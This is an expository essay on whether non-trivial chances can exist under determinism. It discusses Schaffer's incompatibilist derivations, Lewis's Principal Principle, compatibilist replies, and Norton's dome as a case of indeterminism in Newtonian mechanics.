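# Probability in deterministic physics: whether only zero and one make sense, and what follows for avoidable and unavoidable outcomes

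## Determinism, probability and the claim that only zero and one are possible

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. This is hard to reconcile with probability, which we use to reason about events that may or may not happen. Suppose a tossed coin is turning in mid-air. In Newton's mechanics, its height, speed and spin at this moment, along with the state of the air and the table below, already fix which face will end up on top. If that face is heads, tails cannot happen. Yet most people would put the chance of heads at one half and bet accordingly, which raises the question of what "one half" can mean when the result is already fixed.

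According to the zero-or-one claim, every event in a deterministic world has a probability of one if it will happen and zero if it will not, so a coin cannot have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. The philosopher Nina Emery illustrates the intuition with a horse race in *Chance and Determinism*. If the past and the laws already make Always Dreaming the winner of the Kentucky Derby, it seems senseless to add that Classic Empire has a 1/2 chance of winning. People can easily slide from this claim to the bleaker thought that whatever will happen is unavoidable and whatever will not happen is impossible.

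### States, trajectories and Laplace's intelligence

In mechanics, a system's state is the full list of quantities that the laws take as input. For one particle, these are three numbers for position and three for momentum (mass times velocity). For N particles the list has 6N numbers, which physicists treat as the coordinates of one point in a 6N-dimensional space called phase space. Each point in phase space is one possible exact state, or microstate, of the entire system. The system's point moves over time, and its path is called a trajectory. A rough description such as "the coin shows heads" is called a macrostate, and it corresponds to a large region of phase space because many arrangements of the coin's atoms count as heads.

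In these terms, a theory is deterministic if only one trajectory runs through each point. List and Pivato's *Emergent Chance* (2015) calls a history deterministic if, at every point in it, the laws allow only one continuation. Philosophers often talk about possible worlds instead. *Laws of Physics* (2023) defines our world as deterministic if any two worlds that its laws allow agree at all times if they agree at any one time. On this definition, determinism runs both forwards and backwards in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a wide class of physical theories are likewise deterministic in both directions, if they are deterministic at all.

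It is not always clear whether two worlds "agree". *Deterministic Theories* (Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall 2025) asks whether they do if they differ only in that two identical particles have swapped places, and argues that philosophers would do better to treat determinism as a mathematical property of theories than as a relation among worlds. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters little for the coin, because swapping two identical atoms does not turn heads into tails.

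A "complete state" includes more than the state of the coin. If nothing travels faster than light, the state that determines events a month ahead must include everything within a light-month. For example, light from the star Sirius may catch someone's eye tonight and change what that person does next, though a month ago that light was still outside the solar system.

The best-known picture of determinism comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who also did much to build the theory of probability. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of every being at a single instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. One formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". Newton's laws need velocities as well as positions,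 so a modern version would include both. The intelligence illustrates determinism but does not define it, because the laws may fix how a coin lands even if nobody could ever work it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism points out that no finite intelligence, and none that is itself part of the world, could have the computing power to predict the actual future.

### What the word "probability" can name

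Mathematicians mostly agree on the rules, which Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933. No probability is below zero. The event that covers all the possibilities has probability one. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6 and "even" has 3/6. One more definition gives the probability of A given B:

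P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

So the probability that the die shows a one, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

These rules cannot settle the question about the coin. Assigning half to heads and half to tails obeys them, and so does assigning one to heads and zero to tails. Even the rule "give every truth the value one and every falsehood the value zero" satisfies all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) uses this rule as an example of something that obeys the mathematics but fails as an account of probability, on the ground that a probability must at least in principle be able to take intermediate values. This is a reasonable requirement on the concept, but it does not tell us whether any event in a deterministic world has an intermediate value. That depends on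 what the number is supposed to measure, and there are three main candidates.

A probability may be a credence, a particular person's degree of belief. Someone watching a coin toss with no idea how the coin will land has a credence of about one half in heads.

Probability may be the degree of belief that a body of evidence supports, whoever holds it. Laplace's example has three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. Someone who does not know which is which, and is about to draw from the last urn, should give black a probability of one third. If they learn that one of the other urns holds white balls, they should raise the probability to one half, and if they learn that both do, to one. The probability changes because the evidence changes, while the colour of the balls in the last urn stays the same.

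A probability may also be a chance, which holds in the world whatever anyone knows or believes. The standard example is a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Emery requires that chance not depend on our evidence, on how we reason or on what kind of creature we are. This rules out even the credence that a perfectly rational person ought to have, because that credence depends on what the person has had the opportunity to learn. Chance also applies to single cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that, on the ordinary idea of chance, a particular toss has a chance of landing heads even if nobody ever tosses another coin.

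"One half" raises no difficulty as a statement about what the spectators believe or what their evidence supports, but it is harder to defend as the chance of heads on this toss.

### Where zero and one come from

A clock is a simple example of a deterministic system. Its state is the position of the hour hand, a number between 0 and 12, and its law is that the hand turns at a steady rate, so in three hours it moves from x to x + 3 (counting from 0 again after 12). One possible event is that the hand will be in the left half of the dial, between 6 and 12, three hours from now. If the hand is now exactly at 2, it will be at 5, and the event has probability zero. If it is now exactly at 3.5, it will be at 6.5, and the event has probability one. Given any exact starting position, the probability of the event is either zero or one.

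Suppose instead that the hand starts somewhere between 0 and 4, with equal stretches of the dial equally probable. After three hours, the same law puts it somewhere between 3 and 7, again with equal stretches equally probable. A quarter of this range lies beyond 6, so the probability that the hand is in the left half of the dial is 1/4. Nothing random happens during the three hours. The 1/4 is the share of starting positions, those between 3 and 4, that lead to the left half.

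The general case works in the same way. Let F(x) be the state into which the law turns x after a given time, and let E be an event at that later time, which is to say a region of phase space. Collect every starting state x for which F(x) lies in E, and call the collection A. Then

P(E later) = P(A now).

If the system is in one exact state, all the probability is on a single point, which is either in A or outside it, so P(A) is one or zero. If the probability covers many states, some in A and some not, P(A) is between zero and one. A law that is deterministic in both directions never turns two different states into one, so it cannot narrow a spread-out distribution to a single point. Physicists who study gases routinely use this calculation. In the standard approach that Emery describes, the probability that a system in region R of phase space will evolve into region S is the fraction of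 R, by size, that the laws carry into S.

Assigning every event a probability of zero or one therefore requires both the laws and an exact state. Ordinary deterministic laws allow many histories, one for each possible starting state, and do not determine which one is ours. An exotic exception is a "strongly deterministic" theory, which *Laws of Physics* defines as one whose fundamental laws are compatible with exactly one possible world. Under such laws, every event would have probability zero or one with no further input. Newton's laws, by contrast, allow the coin to be spinning a little faster or slower than it is.

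Under an evenly spread distribution, each exact position has probability zero. One therefore can't get the zeros and ones by conditioning that distribution on the exact state with the usual formula, which would divide by zero. One has to either introduce the exact state as a new distribution or use a more general notion of conditional probability.

Anyone who says that the coin's chance of heads must be zero or one therefore has to hold that chance must be calculated from the exact state. Anyone who defends one half as a chance has to explain where the spread-out distribution comes from, and why it is more than a record of what people do not know. I think both the assumption and the explanation are hard to defend, and the calculation above establishes neither.

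### Three claims that people run together

Under the heading "determinism leaves only zero and one", at least three claims are in circulation:

- Under determinism there are no non-trivial chances, meaning chances strictly between zero and one.
- Under determinism no non-trivial probability of any kind is meaningful.
- Under determinism every outcome is either unavoidable or impossible.

The claim that only zero and one are possible has the most support when it is about chance. PhilPapers' *chance and determinism* gives the prima facie case that a deterministic system can evolve in only one way from a given state, so it has chance 1 of evolving in that way. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) raises the same worry for deterministic versions of quantum mechanics, where objective probabilities "seem to be either 0 or 1". List and Pivato call this the orthodox view and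 count Karl Popper, David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer among its defenders. Lewis and Schaffer derive it from what chance is supposed to do. Defenders of this view are called chance incompatibilists. Chance compatibilists, including Barry Loewer, Carl Hoefer and Jenann Ismael, hold that chances other than 0 and 1 can exist in a deterministic world. (The free will debate uses the same labels for a different disagreement, and a person may be a compatibilist in one debate and not the other.) Chance compatibilists usually argue that physics explains the behaviour of gases with probabilities between 0 and 1, and that what people happen to believe cannot explain what a gas does.

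Even if the incompatibilists are right, it does not follow that a probability of one half is meaningless, because credences and evidential probabilities are not chances. List and Pivato describe someone who has watched the first half of an old recorded football match and gives their favourite team a 2/3 probability of winning. The viewer knows the result was settled years ago, but 2/3 is still a sensible number because nothing in the first half rules out either result. It would become zero or one if the viewer acquired complete information about the past, which List and Pivato treat as the mark of a purely epistemic probability.

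One can also show that probabilities between zero and one are useful without saying anything about determinism. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, regards every probability as the output of a method of prediction, which picks out some features of a situation, ignores the rest and computes a number. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. Ten tosses at one half each add up to five, so the predictions are calibrated if five of the ten coins land heads, even if Newton's laws had fixed each landing in advance. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster who called every toss correctly, with ones and zeros, would also pass it and would be far more useful, but no gambler can do that. Höltgen also holds that gambling odds depend on a model as much as any other probability does.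 This view leaves little room for chance as Emery defines it, and none for the idea that probability must be chance to be worth having. The claim that determinism leaves only zero and one for all probability needs that idea as an extra premise, and the incompatibilists' arguments do not establish it.

The claim about avoidability is even less justified, first because probability one is not the same as having to happen. *Is the Reality Criterion Analytic?* (2019), a paper on quantum mechanics, notes that indeterministic laws may give an event probability one even though we may want to deny that anything determined it, and that events of probability zero sometimes seem possible. For example, each exact position of the clock hand has probability zero under the even spread, yet the hand is at one of them. Determinism does provide something stronger than a probability of one, because the state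 and the laws together entail the landing. But the argument then rests on that entailment, and the probability adds nothing to it.

Even if the past and the laws entail that a coin will land heads on the table, the landing is not obviously unavoidable. Suppose a bystander could reach out and catch the coin but will not. The state that fixes the landing includes the bystander's hand at rest. Fatalism, the thesis that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does, implies that the coin would land heads even if the bystander reached out. Determinism does not imply this. Whether the bystander is really able to reach out, given that the past and the laws fix that the hand stays still, is an old and hard question. But it is a question about ability, and it would be just as hard if the compatibilists were right and the coin had a chance of one half of landing heads, because the past and the laws would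 still fix the landing.

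## The argument that a determined event has chance zero or one

Karl Popper and David Lewis both held that a deterministic world has no chances except zero and one. Popper wrote in *Quantum Theory and the Schism in Physics* that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". He concluded that the only reasonable option for determinists is to treat the probabilities of classical physics as degrees of belief. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis considered how to reconcile chance with determinism and answered, "it can't be done". If a coin's chance of heads is zero or one, he wrote, it cannot also be 50%.

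Barry Loewer remarks in *Determinism and Chance* (2001) that neither gave much of an argument. Popper's confidence comes partly from his theory that a chance is a propensity, meaning the strength of a situation's tendency to produce a certain result. If a law guarantees the result, that strength can only be one. Loewer also constructs, but does not endorse, an argument that does not depend on Popper's theory. Laplace's intelligence would know every fact that the physical theory can express, which leaves no further fact for "the chance of heads is one half" to describe, so the number can only measure somebody's ignorance.

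This argument does not show that chances between zero and one only measure ignorance. The positions and speeds of the air molecules in a room determine its temperature, and nobody concludes from this that temperature measures ignorance. Likewise, Laplace's intelligence might know that the coin will land heads and also know, from the same data, that its chance of heads was one half. An incompatibilist has to show that a chance between zero and one, unlike a temperature, cannot be an objective fact determined by the microscopic details. Jonathan Schaffer made the best-known attempt.

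### What a number must do to count as a chance

Many quantities obey the axioms of probability without being chances. Loewer gives the example of the areas of regions on a tabletop, measured so that the whole table has area one. In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer (2007) therefore asks what role a function must play to count as chance. The function takes a proposition, a time and a possible world, and returns a number. The time matters because chances change. In Lewis's example, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45. It is 100% from 11:49, when the walker reaches the centre.

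On Schaffer's account, six links define the role of chance:

- Credence: what someone knows about the chance of an event should guide how strongly they believe in it.
- Possibility: an event that has some chance of happening is possible.
- Time: only future events have chances other than zero and one.
- Intrinsic sameness: if someone repeats an experiment exactly, the chances stay the same.
- Law: the laws of nature determine the chances.
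- Causation: a chance that helps to explain how a cause led to its effect must concern something that happens between the two.

The link to intrinsic sameness depends on repeating an experiment exactly. For a coin toss, that means duplicating the whole set-up and not just the coin. A coin biased towards heads, for example, would probably show less of that bias in the Moon's weaker gravity. *Are objective chances compatible with determinism* (Bradley 2017), a survey of the dispute, takes this example from Donald Gillies.

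Schaffer argues that in a deterministic world a function that assigns only zeros and ones fits all six links. A function that assigned the coin a chance of one half would fit the links to time, intrinsic sameness and causation well enough, but it would break the links to credence, possibility and law. Schaffer derives a contradiction from each of the last three.

### The derivation from credence

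In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis introduced the link between chance and belief through a short questionnaire. Suppose someone is sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else relevant. Lewis answers that this person should be 50% confident that it will land heads. If the person also learns that the coin's weight is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but is still sure that the chance this time is 50%, the answer is still 50%. This evidence bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance, and the person's view of the chance has not changed. Now suppose that it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin fell heads. The person can still be sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but should now be nearly certain that the coin fell heads.

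Lewis calls evidence admissible if it affects beliefs about an outcome only by affecting beliefs about its chance. The coin's record is admissible and the witness's report is not. He then states a rule that he thinks captures everything we know about chance, the Principal Principle. Let C be the credences that a reasonable person would start with, before any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any evidence that is admissible at that time and compatible with X. Then

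C(A given X and E) = x.

A person who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. In Lewis's example, someone gives 27% credence to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance, and 51% to an 80% chance. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

Lewis held that two kinds of information are generally admissible: everything that has happened up to the time in question, and the laws of nature. He took the two together to be admissible as well. Let H be the complete history of the world up to noon and L the laws. Suppose that the world is deterministic, that the coin will land heads, and that its chance of heads at noon is one half. The contradiction takes three steps:

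1. H and L together are admissible, so by the Principal Principle C(heads given X, H and L) = 1/2.
2. Because the world is deterministic, H and L entail heads, so C(heads given X, H and L) = 1.
3. One half is not one, so the chance of heads was not one half.

The same reasoning rules out any chance of heads other than one if the coin will land heads, and any other than zero if it will land tails. Schaffer uses a shortened form of the principle, which also assumes that history and laws fix the chances, but the longer form gives the same result without that assumption.

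The derivation assumes that the full history (H) and the laws (L) are jointly admissible. *Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) quotes a passage in which Carl Hoefer denies this. If H and L entail that the coin lands heads, they carry as much information about the outcome as possible, and they do not carry it by way of the chance. Neither H nor L entails the outcome alone, so each might be admissible while the two together are not. The question hardly arises in a world with indeterministic laws, because there even H and L together leave the toss open. Lewis had such a world in mind. He thought a coin toss was genuinely chancy because air resistance depends partly on the chance making and breaking of chemical bonds, and he offered radioactive decay as an example to readers who doubted it.

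Lewis's definition of admissibility cannot settle whether H and L are admissible. Together they make a reasonable person certain of heads. If the chance of heads is one, they can do this entirely by making the person certain of that chance, so they can count as admissible. If the chance is one half, they make the person certain of heads despite the chance, so they are inadmissible. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing the chance, which the derivation was supposed to establish. Incompatibilists need some independent reason to count the whole past as admissible. The natural one is that a chance at noon should already reflect everything that has happened by noon. Many people share that intuition, and Aidan Lyon, whom Bradley cites, regards the admissibility of history and laws as clear. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, finds no agreement among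 philosophers about what admissible evidence is, and argues that Lewis's theory conflicts with the chances that physicists use in statistical mechanics.

One can also give up the idea that every chance belongs to a time. The theory in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, a chapter in *A Companion to David Lewis*, has to do this. Its deterministic chances guide credence and have a place in the laws, but they are not tied to times, so they do not exactly satisfy Lewis's principles that mention a time.

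### The derivation from possibility

If there is some chance between zero and one that Sally will come to the party, then she may come and she may not. Emery uses this example in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation* to introduce a connection between chance and possibility that any theory of chance must either respect or explain away. Schaffer states the connection precisely in his Realization Principle, according to which an event with a chance greater than zero at some time happens in some possible world with the same laws as ours and the same history up to that time.

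Suppose again that the coin will land heads in a deterministic world. Determinism means that the toss lands heads in every world with the same laws and the same past. By the Realization Principle, the chance of tails is therefore zero and the chance of heads is one. This derivation does not rely on claims about belief or evidence, so disputes about admissibility do not affect it. It requires that any event with a positive chance be possible, but not that every possible event have a positive chance. The clock hand that stops at a point of probability zero is therefore not a counterexample, because it shows only that some possible events have probability zero.

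Bradley argues in the opposite direction, from non-trivial chance to indeterminism. If heads and tails both have a positive chance, there are two worlds with the same laws and the same past in which the coin lands differently, and such worlds are by definition indeterministic. The Realization Principle and the definition of determinism compare the same worlds, so anyone who accepts the principle as Schaffer words it has already accepted that non-trivial chance requires indeterminism.

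The disputed premise is therefore that "possible" must mean compatible with the laws and the exact past. Ordinary remarks about Sally do not obviously commit anyone to this. Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, accepts the informal idea that whatever has a chance can happen, but rejects the formal principle, which makes incompatibilism almost irresistible. On Eagle's view, what "can" happen depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed, and these usually do not include the complete state of the universe.

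John Bigelow, John Collins and Robert Pargetter proposed a weaker formal principle, the Basic Chance Principle, in 1993. It requires a world with the same past and the same chance for the event, in which the event happens, but it does not require the same laws. As Glynn points out, a deterministic world can satisfy it. For example, the coin could land tails in a second world whose history up to noon is identical to ours but whose laws are not deterministic. If the chance of tails is one half in both worlds, the principle allows a chance of one half in ours.

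There is a case for Schaffer's stronger version, though. Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter require a shared past because events in a world with a very different past seem irrelevant to what can happen here. The same could be said of a world with different laws. Pigs fly in some such worlds, but this gives no pig here a chance of flying. The Basic Chance Principle guards against this by requiring the chances to match, but then we can't use it to determine whether the coin's chance was one half to begin with. Schaffer's principle comes close to assuming incompatibilism, while the Basic Chance Principle hardly limits chance in a deterministic world.

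### The derivation from law

Physical law fixes the half-life of a radioactive substance, and with it the chance that a given atom will decay this year. Schaffer generalises this into the Lawful Magnitude Principle: if the chance of an event at some time is x, then the laws and the history up to that time entail that it is x. Schaffer argues that "laws at deterministic worlds do not project chances". Newton's laws, for example, relate forces, masses and motions. Combined with the history of the world up to noon, they entail that the coin will land heads, but they do not give that outcome a fractional chance. The only chances one could extract from them are one for heads and zero for tails.

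The argument holds only if the laws are the fundamental ones. Genetics, meteorology and the physics of gases all use probabilistic laws, and Glynn's reply to Schaffer depends on counting these as laws too. Whether they are laws depends on what a law is, and Lewis's theory of laws causes trouble for his view of chance. On that theory, the laws are the regularities that follow from the best system for describing the world's history, the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. The chances are whatever the probabilistic laws of that system give. Loewer, drawing on the physicist and philosopher David Albert, argues that the best system for a Newtonian world contains Newton's laws, a statement that the universe began in a special, highly ordered condition, and a probability distribution spread evenly over the exact states compatible with that beginning. The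 two additions to Newton's laws make the system only slightly more complex but much more informative. If Loewer is right, probabilities between zero and one follow from the laws of a deterministic world.

Schaffer answers with a rival system that consists of the fundamental laws and the exact initial state of the universe. Where the laws are deterministic, this system entails every detail of the world's history, so Loewer's system cannot be more informative. The comparison then depends on simplicity. Hoefer asks whether the exact initial state adds infinite complexity to a system, adds just one more proposition, or falls somewhere in between, and observes that Lewis's theory does not settle the question. It is hard to see how a system could count as simple if it lists the exact state of every particle in the universe, in numbers that generally have infinitely many decimal places.

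Schaffer's rival system also has the awkward consequence of turning accidental regularities into laws. Lewis counts as laws the regularities that the best system entails, and a system that entails every detail of history entails every regularity. If every coin that a certain mint struck one March happened to land heads on its first toss, that would be a law of nature. A theory of laws is largely meant to tell such accidents apart from laws. The derivation from law therefore looks like the weakest of the three. It works if a law must belong to fundamental physics, but Lewis's theory does not impose that condition, and the package Schaffer uses to defend the result would erase the distinction between laws and accidents.

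### Which links belong on the list

In each of the three derivations, Schaffer's formal principle refers to the complete history and all the laws, which under determinism fix whether the event happens. Someone who thinks that chances depend on less than the complete state of the world can therefore object to all three. The argument still has some force, because the links from chance to credence, possibility and law are separate ordinary beliefs about chance, and the incompatibilist reading of each is natural. Eagle, who defends deterministic chance, agrees with Schaffer that no earlier account of it satisfies everything we believe about chance.

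The result also depends on which links one puts on the list. Bradley has a longer list of thirteen, including that observed frequencies are evidence of chances and that chances explain frequencies. Suppose a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses. If the chance of heads is one half on every toss, that is about the number to expect, and the record is good evidence for the chance. If the chances are all zeros and ones, they are 503 ones and 497 zeros that match the results toss by toss. Nobody could use the first 900 results to estimate the chance on toss 901, and citing these chances to explain the results would only repeat the results. Incompatibilists can reply that the laws and the exact states explain each landing completely, leaving nothing for a chance of one half to explain. But then the deterministic laws also explain the results without the chances of zero and one, which add nothing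 to the explanation.

Glynn finds another difficulty in the link between chance and causation, which Schaffer considers harmless. Many philosophers believe that a cause normally raises the chance of its effect, as throwing a stone at a window raises the chance that the window breaks. But if the stone is thrown in a world with only trivial chances, the chance of no throw is zero. The usual formula then gives no value for the chance of breakage given no throw, so there is nothing to compare, and no cause in a deterministic world would raise the chance of anything. This objection is easier to escape than the one about frequencies. An incompatibilist can compare the actual chance of breakage, which is one, with the chance there would have been if the stone had stayed on the ground, which is presumably zero. Glynn concedes that his formulation of the link between chance and causation is contentious.

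### Bradley's survey of the replies

Bradley sorts the attempts to reconcile chance with determinism into three families. The first, which goes back to Henri Poincaré and which Michael Strevens has worked out in most detail, concerns systems like a tossed coin, in which tiny differences in the starting state change the result. If the starting states that lead to heads are thoroughly mixed with those that lead to tails, almost any smooth probability distribution over starting states gives heads about the same probability, and that stable value could be taken as the chance of heads. Bradley notes that a deterministic world still has one actual starting state with one outcome, and that the mixing depends on describing the outcomes as heads or tails rather than more finely.

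The second family consists of theories like Loewer's, which base chances on the overall pattern of events. Bradley raises a dilemma for these theories using two worlds whose different starting states come from the same probability distribution. If each world is possible by the laws of the other, Bradley argues, the worlds are not really deterministic, and if not, the chances are not genuine. The first half of this dilemma fails because determinism, as Bradley defines it, constrains only worlds that agree at some time. Two worlds that start out differently never do, so they can both obey the same deterministic laws. The dilemma does draw attention to a point Bradley takes from Eric Winsberg, that the distribution covers many starting states although only one was ever actual. Whether the others matter to what is possible now is again the dispute over the Realization Principle.

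The third family, which includes Glynn's theory and List and Pivato's, assigns chances at coarser levels of description, and Bradley is most sympathetic to it. If possibility and determinism are also relative to a level, a chance of one half for heads shows only that the world is indeterministic when described in terms of coins. It could still be deterministic when described in terms of particles.

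Bradley also asks whether the dispute is merely verbal, since nobody denies that these higher-level probabilities exist and are useful. Lewis called them "counterfeit chances", Lyon calls them "counterfactual probabilities", and Schaffer calls them "epistemic chances". Schaffer doesn't count them as chances proper because, although they play the role of chance to some extent, the chances of fundamental physics play it better. Bradley answers that anyone who reserves the word for the fundamental level has to show that there is such a level and a vocabulary that describes it perfectly. The survey reaches no verdict, but describes a real tension between the core ideas of chance and determinism and several ways to relieve it.

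### Epistemic chance

Even if Schaffer's argument succeeds, a spectator need not be certain of either result. Suppose an incompatibilist, who thinks the chance of heads is either zero or one, has no idea which way the coin will land and gives 50% credence to each chance. By Lewis's rule for averaging, this person's credence in heads should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or one half. By the same rule, an incompatibilist who knows that nine in ten tosses of a bent coin land heads should have a credence of 0.9 in heads. Incompatibilists therefore bet at the same odds as someone who thinks the chance itself is one half or nine tenths.

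Schaffer does not propose that scientists stop using probabilities between zero and one. His paper closes with a section on epistemic chance, his name for the probabilities that deterministic sciences use. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, which defends compatibilism, uses the example that roundabouts make accidents less likely. An incompatibilist will probably agree, and add only that roundabouts lower an epistemic probability, while the chance of an accident at a given junction tomorrow is already zero or one. A town council that wanted fewer accidents would have the same reason to build roundabouts on either view.

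## Whether classical physics is deterministic

Arguments for the zero-or-one claim assume a deterministic world, and Newton's mechanics is the usual example. David Malament, in *Norton's Slippery Slope*, traces the belief that Newton's laws are deterministic to a theorem about differential equations. Under this theorem, a particle's starting position and velocity allow exactly one motion if the force on it varies smoothly enough from place to place. Where the force varies too abruptly, the theorem does not apply, and the same start may allow several motions. Determinism allows only one trajectory through each state, so a single example with two solutions would show that Newton's mechanics is not deterministic.

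### Norton's dome

The philosopher of science John Norton published such an example in 2003, and the web page Norton's *The Dome* gives a short version. A point mass, which has mass but no size, sits at rest on the highest point of a frictionless dome. Let r be its distance from the top, measured along the surface. At distance r, the surface lies (2/3g) × r^(3/2) below the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Norton chose this shape so that gravity pulls a unit mass outwards along the surface with a force of exactly √r. Force equals mass times acceleration, so

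r'' = √r,

where r'' is the acceleration along the surface. At the top, r is zero and so is the force, and one solution is that the mass stays there for ever. But for any moment T there is another solution:

r = 0 until T, and r = (t − T)⁴ / 144 from then on.

Differentiating (t − T)⁴ / 144 twice gives (t − T)² / 12, which is the square root of (t − T)⁴ / 144, and this confirms the solution. The mass has moved 1/144 of a unit of length one second after T, and 1/9 after two seconds. It may have sat still for a day or a million years beforehand, and it can slide off in any direction.

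This motion breaks no law at any moment, although it seems to breach Newton's first law, which says that a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. At T the mass is still at the top, where both the force and the acceleration are zero. At every later moment it is away from the top and has the acceleration that the force there produces. T is the last moment of rest, and there is no first moment of motion, because there is always another moment between T and any later one.

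Norton makes the result less surprising by running the motion backwards. If someone slides the mass up from the rim too slowly, it stops short of the top and slides back, and if they slide it too fast, it passes over. At exactly the right speed, it comes to rest at the top and can stay there. Newton's laws also work in reverse, so they allow a mass to rest at the top and then slide down. This argument fails on a hemispherical dome, where a mass with just the right speed would take infinitely long to reach the top.

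### Indeterminism without probabilities

The laws allow the mass to start moving at any time, but they don't assign a probability to its starting in the next minute. Norton accepts that the dome's symmetry makes it natural to treat all directions as equally probable, but there is no comparable way to treat the starting times. If the mass were equally likely to start in every future second, each second would need a probability of zero, because any larger probability would add up to more than one over enough seconds. But adding up all those zeros gives a probability of zero that the mass ever moves.

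One could instead borrow the rule for radioactive decay and say that, as long as the mass has not moved, its probability of starting to move in the next second stays the same. This rule is consistent, but it requires an average waiting time. Physics gives one for radium, but nothing about the dome, the mass or gravity determines whether it should be a second or a century.

Adlam (2022) suggests in *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* that people who think of the past as producing the future will presumably take a failure of determinism as a sign of chancy processes, since something has to determine what happens next. The dome is a counterexample, because its laws allow more than one future but assign no chances to them. A chance incompatibilist should therefore not treat indeterminism as sufficient for non-trivial chances.

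Vanpoucke and Wenmackers (2020), in *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems*, added assumptions to the dome problem to obtain probabilities. They replaced continuous time with infinitely small steps, which makes the motion deterministic, and let the mass start infinitely close to the top with an infinitely small velocity. They then spread probability evenly over these starting states. The mass slides off at once from almost all of them, so immediate sliding has probability one and any measurable delay has probability zero. In a two-dimensional cross-section of the dome, the mass has probability 1/2 of sliding down each side.

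These numbers come from the spread of starting states, as the 1/4 did for the clock hand, not from Newton's laws. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers say that a lopsided spread would change the numbers, and that if some mechanism places the mass on the dome, the probabilities should reflect how it works. They also give probability zero to the one start Norton stipulates, with the mass exactly at the top and exactly at rest.

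### Objections to the dome

Many people object that the dome is too idealised to show anything about physics. No real surface is frictionless and perfectly rigid, and quantum mechanics forbids placing a mass exactly at the top and exactly at rest. In his 2008 journal article *The Dome*, Norton replies that the example tests Newton's theory and does not describe any real object. Malament adds that textbooks use the same idealisations for ordinary smooth ramps, where they cause no indeterminism.

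The size of the body matters more. *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) proved that a rigid sphere of any radius above zero cannot leave the top spontaneously. The sphere's centre follows a gentler curve than the dome's surface, so near the top, the speed it could have gained from gravity is proportional to the distance its centre has moved. Each doubling of that distance would therefore take the same time, and because starting from zero requires infinitely many doublings, the sphere never gets away. For a point mass, the speed is proportional to r^(3/4), where r is the distance from the top along the surface. Each doubling of r then takes about 16% less time than the next, so infinitely many doublings add up to a finite time.

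The result holds whether the sphere rolls or slides. Chen and Kuo extend it to some other shapes, but not to every body with volume, since one with a sharp tip may not meet their conditions. The popular picture of a ball rolling off the dome by itself is therefore wrong. However, the result does not apply to Norton's point mass, and point masses are standard in Newtonian mechanics.

Malament traces the problem to the shape of Norton's dome. Towards the top, the dome flattens out at a rate that grows without limit, so its curvature there is infinite. On a dome with finite curvature everywhere, the motion is always unique. The infinite curvature also makes Norton's dome "infinitely slippery", because a mass at the top with any sideways speed, however small, flies off into the air. Malament therefore suggests another analysis, which treats the dome as a golf tee. A mass at the top with some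 speed leaves the tee and falls along a parabola, and a mass with no speed follows a parabola that lasts zero seconds, so it stays put. Both analyses apply to a mass at rest at the top, but they give different answers about whether it can leave.

Norton replies that textbooks allow less smooth surfaces. The sharp edge of a table, for example, has neither a definite curvature nor a definite slope. The dome is also not essential, because a ball of electric charge whose density is proportional to 1/√r would push a small charge away from its centre with a force proportional to √r. The density is infinite at the centre, but the force is ordinary electrical repulsion.

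A mass stays on top of any dome with finite curvature, however sharp, and can leave only when the curvature is infinite. Norton denies that this sudden change discredits the limiting case. For instance, the stresses in a loaded beam supported at both ends are determinate if the beam is at all elastic and indeterminate if it is perfectly rigid. Nobody concludes from this that rigid beams have no place in Newtonian mechanics.

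One could also add a law that excludes the unwanted motions. Alexandre Korolev, in *Indeterminism, Asymptotic Reasoning, and Time Irreversibility in Classical Physics*, argues that leaving out the Lipschitz condition lets in solutions that are physically impossible. Applied to a force, the condition requires the difference in force between any two places to be no more than some fixed multiple of the distance between them. The dome violates it, because √r is 10 times r when r is 0.01 and 100 times r when r is 0.0001. Norton answers that the condition guarantees a unique motion but is not necessary for one. If the mass obeys r'' = √r and starts from r = 0 with some outward speed, the equation has only one solution even though the condition fails there. A law that required the condition would therefore rule out well-behaved motions too.

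Nineteenth-century physicists' belief in determinism did not rest on such conditions. Van Strien (2014), in *The Norton Dome and the Nineteenth Century Foundations of Determinism*, found that they mainly treated determinism as a presupposition of physical theories, while philosophers today usually treat it as a property of the equations. A system like the dome therefore need not have conflicted with the earlier view.

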